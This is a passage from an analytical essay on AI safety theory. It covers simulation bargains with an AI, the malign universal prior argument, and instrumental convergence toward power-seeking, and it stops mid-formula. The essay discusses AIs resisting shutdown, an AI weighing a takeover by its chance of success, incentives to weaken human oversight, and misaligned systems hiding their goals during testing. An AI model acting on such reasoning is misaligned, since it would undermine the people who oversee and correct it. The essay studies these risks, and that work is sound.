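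The attack works only if the machine reasons about the causes of its sensor data, expects distant superintelligences to have a stake in what happens here and a suitable decision theory, and has a goal that depends on those causes. The plain cube maximiser has no such goal, because its definition of a cube doesn't refer to a programmer. But a machine that learned the definition from labelled pictures, and aims at whatever the labeller had in mind, could be vulnerable.

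The machine does the damage by acting on its own predictions, without any contact from the distant superintelligence. This is one reason Yudkowsky advises keeping limited AIs from thinking about aliens. Arbital adds that designers could make dangerous actions require a direct signal, such as a physical switch, so that no belief about the environment could trigger them by itself.

One commenter on the entry expects ordinary learning to help, because a machine that wrongly predicts a hundred times that it is in a simulation should become less confident that it is in one. That would work against simulators who reveal themselves early or often. But if the simulators imitated ordinary life perfectly until the one decision they cared about, every copy would remember the same hundred uneventful results, so the machine couldn't use them to tell which copy it was.

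### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory avoids the question of which copy the agent is. An updateless agent chooses a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation it might face. It picks the policy with the highest expected utility according to the beliefs it had before making any observations, and follows that policy whatever it observes.

Suppose the AI initially gives a probability *r* to people succeeding, and expects that if they do, they will run *n* simulations and pay *R* planets in each. If it loses *C* planets by complying in the real world, an updateless AI with linear utility complies when

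*r* × *n* × *R* > (1 − *r*) × *C*

Suppose *r* is 5%, *R* is 10 planets and *C* is one planet. With one simulation, the AI compares 0.5 with 0.95 and refuses. With two, it compares 1.0 with 0.95 and complies. Dividing the same 20 planets among a million simulations would make no difference, because only the total number of planets offered matters.

An ordinary agent that updates its beliefs reaches the same decision if it gives equal weight to every copy, real or simulated, after allowing for how likely each world is. With two simulations, its probability of being simulated is

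*p* = 0.05 × 2 / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95) ≈ 9.5%

which is just above the threshold of 9.1%. With a million simulations it is almost certain that it is simulated, but its share of the 20 planets is so small that the threshold also rises to almost 100%, and it still only just complies. Updateless decision theory therefore doesn't remove Matolcsi's incentive.

The argument depends on an assumption about how to count copies. The simulated AIs exist in worlds where people succeed and the real one in a world where they fail, so Elga's principle doesn't require the AI to weigh them equally unless both outcomes occur in one larger reality. An agent that doesn't consider a world more probable just because it contains more copies would keep *p* at 5%. If it also considered only its own ten planets, it would refuse however many simulations people ran.

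The theory also changes what happens when the AI discovers that it is real. After filling a few galaxies with cubes, an ordinary AI might become confident that nobody would simulate so much, and take the Earth back, so Matolcsi insists that it rewrite its code early. An updateless AI would keep the bargain without rewriting its code, provided the people offering the reward could predict that it would. Some commenters doubt that this is rational. If only one world exists and the AI now knows which one, they see no reason for it to keep a bargain with people in worlds that turned out not to exist.

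One reader suggested that an AI could defeat the scheme by winning, then running simulations in which copies that ignored people did well, and running far more of them than people could. This might work against an agent impressed by the number of copies. A paperclip maximiser with linear utility has no reason to do it, since it could have used any planet it gives to a copy for paperclips anyway.

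An updateless cube maximiser can ignore simulated copies of itself, even a million of them, if the cubes in the simulation aren't real and nobody outside rewards what the copies do. Their choices then add nothing to the total, so it judges a policy only by what the real machine does. But if the goal is to serve whoever causes the keystrokes, choosing a policy in advance doesn't settle whose wishes count.

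### When the agent is deceived

To deceive an agent, someone has to give it a false belief on purpose. The rival who hung a photograph in the warehouse deceived the machine by making it think that the cubes were probably there. The philosophers who wrote to Dr. Evil didn't deceive him, because everything in their message was true and, if Elga is right, he should respond by assigning a 50% chance to being the duplicate. The duplicate had a false belief about who he was, but the message gave him a reason to doubt it.

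In Matolcsi's scheme, the AI in the real world may spare the Earth and never receive a planet. If the promise was sincere and the AI judged the probabilities well, nobody deceived it. The AI is like a homeowner who buys fire insurance and never has a fire. Matolcsi says in a footnote that the word "bamboozle" in his title is misleading, since the scheme is an exchange between luckier and unluckier worlds.

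The simulated AI has more reason to complain of deception, because its simulators show it a sky full of stars that may not exist. It isn't deceived about being simulated, though, if it already thinks that likely. Matolcsi also considers interfering with its reasoning so that it wrongly concludes that people had almost no chance of success. A real AI that concluded the same would have less reason to trust its conclusion. The interference would plainly deceive the simulated AI, and Matolcsi isn't sure it would be ethical.

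A superintelligence that wants to influence our AI would do best to make it expect simulations without actually running any. Arbital mentions this possibility, which would be deception even though our AI reached the false belief through its own reasoning. But a commenter on the entry points out that if our AI is good enough at spotting bluffs, the superintelligence will run the simulations after all. Our AI's belief would then be correct, and a safeguard that removed only false beliefs would not remove it. Our AI could then serve the wrong programmer without having been deceived, because the fault would be in how its designers wrote the goal.

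## How the agent's prior could be exploited

Simulators can influence the machine only if it gives some weight to the possibility that they exist. Its initial weight depends on its prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before it has any evidence. Theorists often give an ideal learner such as AIXI the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. Paul Christiano has argued that, under this prior, intelligent beings who live inside some of the learner's hypotheses could gain control of its predictions.

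### Predicting with every program

The universal prior, as before, gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Here each program prints a string of 0s and 1s, which stands for everything the agent's sensors will ever record. The prior weight of a record that begins with *x* is

M(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

where the sum runs over every program *p* whose output begins with *x*. To predict the next bit *b*, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out, the agent calculates M(*xb*) / M(*x*), the share of the surviving weight that belongs to programs that print *b* next.

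Suppose a detector on a conveyor belt records a 1 for a cube and a 0 for a gap, and has so far recorded 0101. Suppose also that the only programs matching this record are a 10-bit program that prints 01 over and over and a 13-bit program that prints 01 twice and then only 1s. The first would have eight times the weight of the second, so the machine would assign a probability of 8/9 to a gap coming next. If a gap came, it would rule out the second program.

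The prior also guarantees a limit on how wrong the agent's predictions can be over time. If a program of ℓ bits generates the true record, M(*x*) never falls below 2^(−ℓ). If the agent's surprise at each bit is measured as −log₂ of the probability it gave that bit, its total surprise over all time is at most ℓ bits. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) states a related theorem for worlds that involve chance, as long as a program can compute the probabilities. With enough observations, the predictions become accurate. However, no computer can calculate M exactly, because some programs run for ever without printing anything more, and no general method identifies them all.

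### Life inside a short program

In *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano (2011) discussed attempts to define a person's values or behaviour mathematically, using the shortest program that reproduces a record of them. If the universe has a short description, that program may describe the whole universe and so reveal little about the person. Someone with far more computing power might also simulate the person's situation and alter it, which would change what the definition picks out.

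Christiano developed the idea in a 2016 post on what the universal prior actually looks like. He imagined people who feed an AI the bits from a camera and use its predictions to make economically important decisions. A program that predicts those bits by simulating our universe has to specify the laws of physics and then locate this one camera among everything that exists. The instructions for locating the camera are probably long, even though the laws may be short.

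Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, explains how a dishonest program could do better. Some very short programs describe universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule. He guesses that the program would take 16 bytes: 6 for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and 2 for an instruction for reading the output. Nobody knows whether a pattern that small could produce intelligent life, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes.

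The inhabitants might discover that their physics is simple and conclude that their universe has significant weight in the universal prior. They could then study which other civilisations use the prior to make decisions, and guess which events in their own universe a program would read as output. They could control those events to print an accurate copy of a decision maker's camera record. Before an important decision, they would print a false prediction that led to a result they wanted, such as the decision maker building a machine that shares their goals.

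One objection is that a program which predicts well and then cheats must be longer than one that only predicts well. Xu replies that the program needs to contain only the physics and the reading instruction, because the inhabitants work out the cheating strategy for themselves.

### Ten bits

The argument depends on which program is shorter. The lengths below are invented:

| What the program must specify | Honest program | Manipulators' program |
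|---|---|---|
| Laws and starting state of a universe | 400 bits | 400 bits |
| Where to read the output | 300 bits to find the camera | 90 bits to find the inhabitants' broadcasts |
| Which broadcast to follow | none | 200 bits |
| Total | 700 bits | 690 bits |

The manipulators' program is ten bits shorter than the honest one, so it has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. If these were the only two programs left, the machine would follow the manipulators with 99.9% confidence. If the manipulators' program were ten bits longer instead, it would have only 0.1% of the weight.

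The manipulators save bits by ignoring places that aren't worth influencing. The honest program has to pick out the camera from every spot in the universe, including the insides of stars, while the manipulators' broadcasts imitate only the records behind important decisions. Xu guesses that one decision in a thousand is important enough, which saves about 10 bits. He also guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the manipulators, which saves another 20 to 30 bits. Together these savings would multiply the manipulators' weight by between a billion and a trillion.

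Running more simulations would leave their total weight in the agent's prior about the same. If a civilisation runs a trillion copies of the agent's world, picking out one of them takes about 40 bits, which divides each copy's weight by roughly a trillion.

The inhabitants also can't see their program's output. A critic of the 2016 post argued that this defeats the scheme, because the rules for writing output are separate from the rules that run the universe. If there are 80 output rules, and each might write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing, there are 3^80 possibilities, and intelligence doesn't help the inhabitants choose among them. In *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano answers with a story about a civilisation that sends its message in as many ways as it can, through extremely high-energy experiments, star-sized clumps of matter and a quadrillion cameras.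 Most of these would reach no output. But an ordinary camera on Earth is also an obscure thing for a program to read, and nobody built it to be easy to find.

Christiano's comparison seems the right one, since both programs need some rule for extracting bits, but it doesn't establish that the manipulators' rule is shorter. A reviewer of Xu's post complained that nobody in the debate had tried to count the universes of manipulators for each decision worth manipulating, and without that count the ten bits could favour either program.

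### Limits on the manipulators' computing

The blogger nostalgebraist raised a different difficulty in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024). Nobody in a computable universe can calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. The inhabitants could at most simulate people who use some practical substitute, which would favour programs that give answers quickly over those that run a universe for billions of years before printing anything useful. So the inhabitants can't reason about the universal prior well enough to use their influence over it, and they have no influence over the substitute, which they can reason about.

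A commenter replied that people often influence a process they can't reproduce. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will impress the minister without simulating the government or the other experts. That is true, but the manipulators have a harder job than the expert because they must match a record that Xu thinks would contain at least a million bytes. If their program makes definite predictions, a single wrong bit eliminates it.

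Designers could penalise slow programs. Schmidhuber (2002) proposed the Speed Prior, under which all data that take more than about *n* steps to compute share a total probability of 1/*n*. If the manipulators need 10^30 steps to evolve, study other universes and start broadcasting, their combined share is at most about 10^(−30), equivalent to a penalty of 100 bits. A benign program that simulated our whole universe would be just as slow, so the agent would have to rely on quick approximations. Xu also reports an argument by the AI researcher Evan Hubinger that fast programs could be malign too, because a fast program might search for another procedure and run it, and that procedure might have its own aims.

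### The choice of language

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, or, in the technical version, on the choice of universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) gives the standard reassurance that, for any two such machines U and V, there are positive constants *c* and *C* with

*c* × M_U(*x*) ≤ M_V(*x*) ≤ *C* × M_U(*x*)

for every record *x*. But a constant can be enormous. If translating one language into the other takes a 1,000-bit interpreter, the weights can differ by a factor of 2^1000, and a ten-bit advantage in one language could easily become a disadvantage in the other.

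For pure prediction, Solomonoff's method succeeds in the long run "even for terrible choices" of machine (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) finds a tension in this defence, because different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, but their computable approximations don't always converge. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, concludes that no prior is universal, because a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely.

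An agent that acts on its predictions has less protection, because its actions determine what data it gets. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any computable policy, there is a universal prior that makes an agent like AIXI stick to it. Half of this "dogmatic" prior goes to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward for ever if it deviates. Suppose the policy is to make one cube an hour in the same corner, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the policy's expected reward under an ordinary universal prior is more than 0.01. The dogmatic prior gives that ordinary prior a weight of 0.005. Deviating is then worth at most 0.005, because the zero-reward world adds nothing, while obeying is worth more than 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The agent therefore keeps following the policy and never gets the data that would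 show that deviating is harmless.

This result has been proved, unlike the argument about manipulators, and it does not require any of the programs to contain intelligent life. It shows that a bad prior can ruin an agent permanently, but not that choosing an ordinary programming language would produce such a prior.

Xu suggests that designers could use the choice of language as a defence, by picking the universal machine based on some very precise detail of history. Distant manipulators would then have to simulate that history exactly to know which prior they were trying to influence. This would remove the 20 to 30 bits they save by specialising, unless they have enough computing power to simulate the history or can coordinate with one another.

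### Whether the truth wins in time

If the true program is 700 bits long, the agent's total surprise can't exceed 700 bits. Each time manipulators persuade it to give the truth a probability of only one in a thousand, they use up about 10 of those bits, so they can do this at most about 70 times. Only 70 bad forecasts in all of history would be an excellent record for a weather forecaster, but a single one might be enough to make a cube maximiser hand over its factories.

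A reviewer of Xu's post took the guarantee as evidence that enough training data would remove the manipulators before anyone relied on the predictions. The reviewer also pointed out that the guarantee assumes a computable world, so it fails if the world contains the ideal predictor or responds to its predictions. Christiano replied that manipulators could behave perfectly during training and cheat only on important decisions where nobody can check the answer, or where the check comes after a catastrophe. This reply seems right, because the guarantee limits the total error but not when it occurs.

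Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, calls the world that uses the prior Predictoria and the manipulators' world Adversaria. He observes that if a short description can identify the moments worth manipulating, such moments must eventually become rare, since there are only so many short descriptions. Predictoria should therefore eventually learn that nobody is interfering, but this could take a very long time, and interference around important decisions might remain a concern for many years. In a comment Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai adds that Adversaria could abandon each simulation after interfering and start another that matches the real Predictoria up to the present, so that past observations would not count against the manipulators at any new decision.

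Wyeth, once sceptical of Christiano's argument, now accepts that it has no obvious logical flaw, but still guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'". Adversaria would have to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly and have plenty of computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care about what happens in other universes. They might also have to coordinate with rival manipulators who wanted different things. On coordination, Xu replies that one especially simple universe might outweigh the rest, or that a hundred universes of equal weight could each act with a 1% chance.

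### A simpler version of the argument

David Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) that this kind of exploitation doesn't depend on the universal prior. An agent with any reasonable prior may conclude that powerful civilisations simulate beings in its position at decisive moments. It should then expect its surroundings to change in whatever way the simulators choose.

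Another reviewer of Xu's post reached a similar view and traced the problem to three features of the agent: it prefers simple explanations, its hypotheses are about its own observations, and it can reason well about what other civilisations would do. The reviewer imagines a being whom seven wizards summon to save their world. Physics explains the world perfectly well, but not why the being finds itself to be the summoned one rather than a milkmaid or a patch of sea. A simulation built around the summoned one does explain this, so the being starts working for the simulators instead of the wizards.

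A commenter doubted that any such theory could persuade him to stab his family, because he would never be more than 95% sure of it. Sensible people may well be this cautious, but the ideal predictor compares programs by length and favours one that is 30 bits shorter by odds of a billion to one.

Wyeth points out that the universal prior is more exposed than a careful person would be, partly because it doesn't assume that the predictor is a physical thing inside the world. It therefore gives a low probability to its observations coming from a robot, and favours hypotheses that explain why they do, even if those hypotheses are more complex. An agent that took its own embodiment for granted would give less weight to the manipulators' explanation.

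The simulators in the previous section offered rewards, and an agent could refuse to bargain with them. The manipulators here influence the agent through its beliefs about what will happen, which it has to use under any decision theory. A policy of never giving in might still discourage manipulators who can predict it, but the agent would need a way to recognise that its beliefs resulted from manipulation.

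### From the ideal predictor to real learners

Recent formal work deals mostly with the gap between the ideal predictor and a world that contains it. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to prove that AIXI fails in the ways people commonly allege when it has to be part of its own environment. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a predictor whose forecasts can be used in further hypotheses, which addresses the reviewer's worry about worlds that contain the predictor. However, Christiano expects such a predictor to have the same manipulation problem, because the manipulators can still wait for a decision that nobody can check.

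*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves that another predictor's total error can be lower than that of a version of Solomonoff's method only by as much as the predictor "knew the answer" in advance. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) uses a broad prior for protection. Its agent can't rule out that an event it has never seen will bring the worst possible reward from then on, and it hands control to a human mentor when its expectations fall low enough. The agent's performance guarantee depends on how much weight the prior gives to the true environment, but the agent's caution comes from the breadth of the prior.

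It is much less clear whether any of this applies to systems that people can build. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* makes the connection in its title, and Sterkenburg notes that researchers now regularly invoke Solomonoff's theory to explain deep learning. But a language model does a limited amount of calculation for each word, too little to simulate the evolution of a civilisation. Xu says that Christiano makes roughly the same argument about the prior implicit in neural networks. Manipulators in a neural network would have to be much smaller than a universe, such as a learned procedure with its own goal.

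Christiano himself thinks the problem with the universal prior is unlikely to matter much in realistic cases. It arises when a predictor is much weaker than the agents inside its own hypotheses, and he thinks designers should avoid that situation for other reasons.

### A sound plan and a false picture

A manipulated prior would not change the cube maximiser's goal. Suppose the machine is choosing between its fast and shielded probes, and the manipulators' program has correctly predicted every dust reading for a million years. The program now predicts that both designs will fail and that running a certain long piece of software will produce a better one. That software is a copy of the manipulators, but running it is the right decision given what the machine believes.

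More surveys wouldn't help, because the manipulators would predict those readings correctly too. Good's theorem wouldn't help either, because it measures the benefit of making an observation using the agent's own probabilities.

How badly this affects the machine depends on what its utility function counts. If it counts cubes in camera images, whoever controls the predicted images controls the machine's choices. If it counts cubes in the world, the machine has some protection, because Christiano points out that hypotheses can dominate an agent's expectations about its experiences without dominating what it cares about. Suppose the true hypothesis has one part in 1,025 of the weight, and the machine's choice affects 10^53 cubes if that hypothesis is right but only 10^40 if the manipulators' hypothesis is right. The true hypothesis then accounts for nearly all the difference between the plans,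 so the machine should act on it even while 99.9% sure that the hypothesis is false.

The manipulators could overcome this by making many more cubes in their own universe whenever the machine obeyed. If the machine's utility is linear, a large enough offer would work, for the same reason that its expected utilities may fail to converge. The protection is also weaker for a machine that is still learning what a cube is from labelled pictures, because the manipulators' program would supply the labels too.

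## Will advanced AI systems maximise anything like this?

The cube maximiser's single-mindedness has so far been an assumption. Whether a real AI would behave like it depends on the AI's goals and how far it would go to achieve them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that people often conflate. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power. The strongest, which predictions of catastrophe require, is that these agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

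The example of money shows how much these claims differ. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow adds that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get. Few people who want money or influence also want to rule the world.

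In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom moves from the mildest claim to the stronger one with the word "implying". In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin questions even the mildest claim, because it depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. He doubts that existing accounts of promotion support the dangerous conclusions.

All three claims hold for the cube maximiser because its designers gave it a single goal with no upper limit and nothing else to value. The arguments below are about how closely other agents would resemble it.

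### Must a capable agent maximise expected utility?

Omohundro's traveller, who went round in circles between three cities, illustrates the coherence argument, which rests on a theorem about preferences that meet four conditions. The agent can compare any two options (completeness). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). If it ranks B between A and C, it prefers some gamble between A and C to B, and prefers B to some other gamble between them (continuity). If it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead (independence). An agent that meets all four conditions behaves as if it maximised expected utility. The argument's other premises are that anyone could lead an agent that broke a condition into a series of trades with a guaranteed loss, and that developers and competition would weed out such agents.

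Tarsney is sceptical of this argument, although his own results assume an expected-utility maximiser. He and Thorstad both cite the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that it fails.

One problem is that nobody has shown that violating continuity leads to a guaranteed loss. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-million risk and the same amount to avoid a one-in-a-trillion risk. That may be foolish, but each payment does reduce the agent's risk.

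Another is that competent agents can live with inconsistent preferences, which echoes Bostrom's point about incoherent beliefs. Suppose three directors choose a factory site by majority vote. Alice ranks the sites Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so in principle the board would pay to swap Z for Y, then Y for X, then X for Z, and end up where it started. Companies with boards like this survive because hardly anyone can offer them these trades, and even perfect consistency wouldn't protect them from fraud.

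The most damaging criticism is that the conclusion alone is not enough to predict what an AI will do. Someone who pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple looks inconsistent. But the same trades maximise the utility of a person who likes bananas best at noon, carrots best at one o'clock and apples best at two. Any behaviour, even a lifetime of gardening, maximises some utility function. Predicting that an AI will dismantle Mercury requires knowing something about its utility function, which the theorem doesn't provide.

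Bales thinks a weaker version could still hold. Pressure to perform well may make an AI more consistent in the situations it often meets, especially where others would exploit its mistakes. A trading system might then be very consistent about share prices but have no settled preferences about galaxies.

Designers might also break one of the conditions on purpose. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that a capable agent with a settled goal has an incentive to weaken human oversight, but the argument requires all four conditions. Clark notes that Elliott Thornley's proposal for keeping AI willing to shut down avoids this conclusion by giving the agent incomplete preferences, so it can't compare some pairs of options.

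### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Even if we know nothing about an agent's goal, we can ask how many goals would give it a reason to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) answers this for Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward that depends on its current state.

Here is a small example of the kind their theorem covers. A machine at a junction can switch itself off for good, enter a small room with two positions, or enter a large room with three. It can move around inside a room but can't leave. It maximises its long-run average reward, and each of the six final states, counting being switched off, has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1.

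| Choice | Final positions | Average value of the best one | Share of reward functions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off | 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Small room | 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Large room | 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

The third column is what Turner and colleagues call POWER, the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state *s* and a discount factor γ, which is close to 1 for a patient agent, they define it as

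POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

V* is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and E is the average over reward functions. The definition subtracts R(*s*), the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The fraction in front converts the total into a reward per step.

The proof starts with any reward function that makes switching off the best choice and swaps the reward for being off with the reward for one place in the large room, which makes the large room best. Each function that favours switching off therefore has its own partner that favours the large room, so at least as many functions favour the large room. In fact, more do, because the highest reward could also be in either of the room's two other places. The argument doesn't depend on randomness, since the possible arrangements can be counted.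 Six different rewards can be arranged in 720 ways, and switching off is best in only 120 of them.

The result depends on the agent's patience, since an agent that looks only one step ahead has no general tendency to prefer a state with more options beyond it. The theorem also assumes that the agent can see its whole situation and always finds the best policy. A chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

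Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives every arrangement of rewards the same weight, whereas designers try to choose a good one. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone.

Thorstad observes that an agent could want to keep running to help people or save whales. Resistance to shutdown would make a hostile AI harder to stop, but it isn't evidence that the AI is hostile.

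In his next objection, he replaces the off switch with Dreamland, a large set of connected states that the machine can never leave and where it always does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the junction leads to 15 final positions, and two-thirds of reward functions favour Dreamland. Either designers can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible machine would treat ten ways of counting sheep as much the same. If it would, the number of final states is not a good guide to whether it would accept shutdown. The cube maximiser would certainly treat the ten states as much the same, since none of them contains any cubes.

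Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he is lucky not to be one. His upbringing made the swapped values unlikely, and an AI's training might do the same.

This seems right as an objection to reading the theorem as a forecast. The theorem still counts against the view that only a machine with humanlike ambition would resist being switched off. A forecast would also need an account of which goals training produces. Clark says that Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár took a step in that direction by counting only the goals consistent with an agent's training. They argue that an agent with one of these goals would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, though they too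 assume that training leaves it with such a goal.

### What random goals do and don't predict

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He treats the value she places on each possible outcome as an independent draw from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. In any single decision, she is then equally likely to prefer either of two options, so she is no more likely to prefer survival to destruction, or wealth to poverty, than the reverse. If Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, for example, building up resources first would delay her.

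Some biases do appear when there are more options or later choices to make, including one towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose that one act leads to a single known outcome and two others each have four equally likely outcomes, with no outcome shared between acts. If the outcomes' values all come from the same normal distribution, Sia picks the predictable act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%. This is because she picks the act with the highest expected utility, and a single outcome is more often very good or very bad than an average of four.

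Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later on, which agrees with the example of the two rooms. Each final place is equally likely to suit the machine, and half of them are in the large room, so it goes there half the time. This isn't a bias towards survival, because an agent can survive in a cell where it has no choices.

The other bias he finds is towards keeping the same desires, as Bostrom expected. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. A strict cube maximiser would still reject any change to its goals that meant fewer cubes, but an agent that wasn't a strict maximiser might let its goals drift without a mistake in reasoning.

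Gallow's even odds depend on treating an AI's desires for different outcomes as independent draws. But an AI that values a world with a billion cubes will value a world with a billion and one slightly more, and most goals proposed for an AI link similar outcomes in this way. His result therefore doesn't show that real AI would be indifferent to resources, but anyone who expects it to want them has to say what kind of goal it will have.

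Tarsney's model allows any utility function over a finite set of outcomes. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes, that we have no reason to expect it to favour one outcome over another, and that we can't rule out any utility function. The agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events. Its power at any point is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it could still bring about.

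If one position offers every distribution that another does and some more besides, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Tarsney uses these results to support several items on Bostrom's list:

- A destroyed machine can no longer affect anything. A surviving machine could usually produce the same result by doing nothing, so it has at least as much power.
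- A machine that gets free information can always ignore it, as in Good's theorem, so its range doesn't shrink.
- Money, energy and computing power extend the range in every direction to the extent that they help with any goal whatever, which Tarsney admits is an idealisation.

Tarsney and Gallow reach different verdicts on survival mainly because they describe the choice differently. Gallow lets Sia place different values on being destroyed and on sitting idle, while Tarsney treats them as having the same result. Tarsney's description better fits a machine that counts only cubes.

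Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and in those cases power may not predict anything. Suppose there are four outcomes and the agent can choose between two positions. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| Position | Agent happy with three outcomes of the four | Agent happy with only one outcome of the four |
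|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The figures are expected utilities, where an outcome is worth 1 if the agent is happy with it and 0 otherwise. An agent that is happy with all but one outcome wants protection against that outcome, while an agent that is happy with only one wants a better chance of getting it. Tarsney generalises this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what a random agent will choose.

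Agents that could get nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain, are an exception. Nearly every agent would rank such power above nearly anything else. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0 and ordinary life among people at 0.3. It would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 30%. If it valued ordinary life at 0.95, it would need a chance above 95%. Convergence is therefore most informative about an AI that could plausibly take over, and much less informative about one among many rivals of similar strength.

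Tarsney leaves open whether one agent's power must come at another's expense. If friends ordering pizza would all accept any topping one of them suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. That isn't true of agents that want different things and won't defer. He also doesn't argue that real AI will have anything like random goals, and notes that some agents might dislike seeking power.

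### How training could produce a goal nobody chose

Thorstad sets out a well-known argument by Joe Carlsmith that doesn't rely on random goals. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, and that there will be strong incentives to build them. He expects aligned agents, which want what their designers intended, to be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. He also expects some misaligned agents to seek power over people and eventually disempower all of humanity, which would be an existential catastrophe.

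Carlsmith makes each of these six premises conditional on the ones before it, so their probabilities multiply. If each had a probability of 80%, the conclusion would have a probability of about 26%; at 50% each, it would be about 1.6%. The conclusion's probability therefore depends heavily on the premises about misalignment and power-seeking, which Thorstad disputes.

Misalignment could begin with a reward that doesn't match what the developers want. Thorstad gives the example of a system whose developers wanted it to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the top of the red brick. It learned to stand the red brick on end. The same thing could happen on a larger scale. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials.

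A system can also learn the wrong goal from a good reward, a problem researchers call goal misgeneralisation. One agent that had learned to open chests with keys also learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when it had plenty, it collected more and ignored the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were abundant, but in new surroundings it kept chopping as fast as it could and destroyed the forest.

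Something like a cube maximiser could arise in the same way. If a company rewarded a machine for building strong storage crates, and every strong crate in training happened to be a cube, then "build strong crates" and "build cubes" would earn the same reward. No number of similar examples would distinguish the two goals. The difference would show only when the machine found a way to make cubes that were useless as crates.

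Yudkowsky and Soares expect much stranger results. They compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants and produced people who like sweet food. Once people understood enough chemistry, they invented sweeteners with no calories. That would have been hard to predict from the selection pressure alone, or from the behaviour of our ancestors, who had no way to make the sweeteners. An AI's goals might similarly fit its training well until it had options that its trainers never gave it.

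Better inspection might reveal the problem first, but Richard Ngo and Bales, whom Thorstad cites, argue that advanced systems are complex and hard to interpret, and that one with unwanted goals may have an incentive to hide them. The machine that cooperated for ten years before trying to seize control would pass most tests during those years.

### Why training might not produce a maximiser

Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to worry about it. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to care far too little about people losing control, or value something else so much that achievable amounts of it would outweigh that loss.

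A simple formula shows what the second possibility requires. Let *N* be the number of cubes, and let *H* be 1 if people keep control of their future and 0 if they lose it:

U = *N* + *W* × *H*

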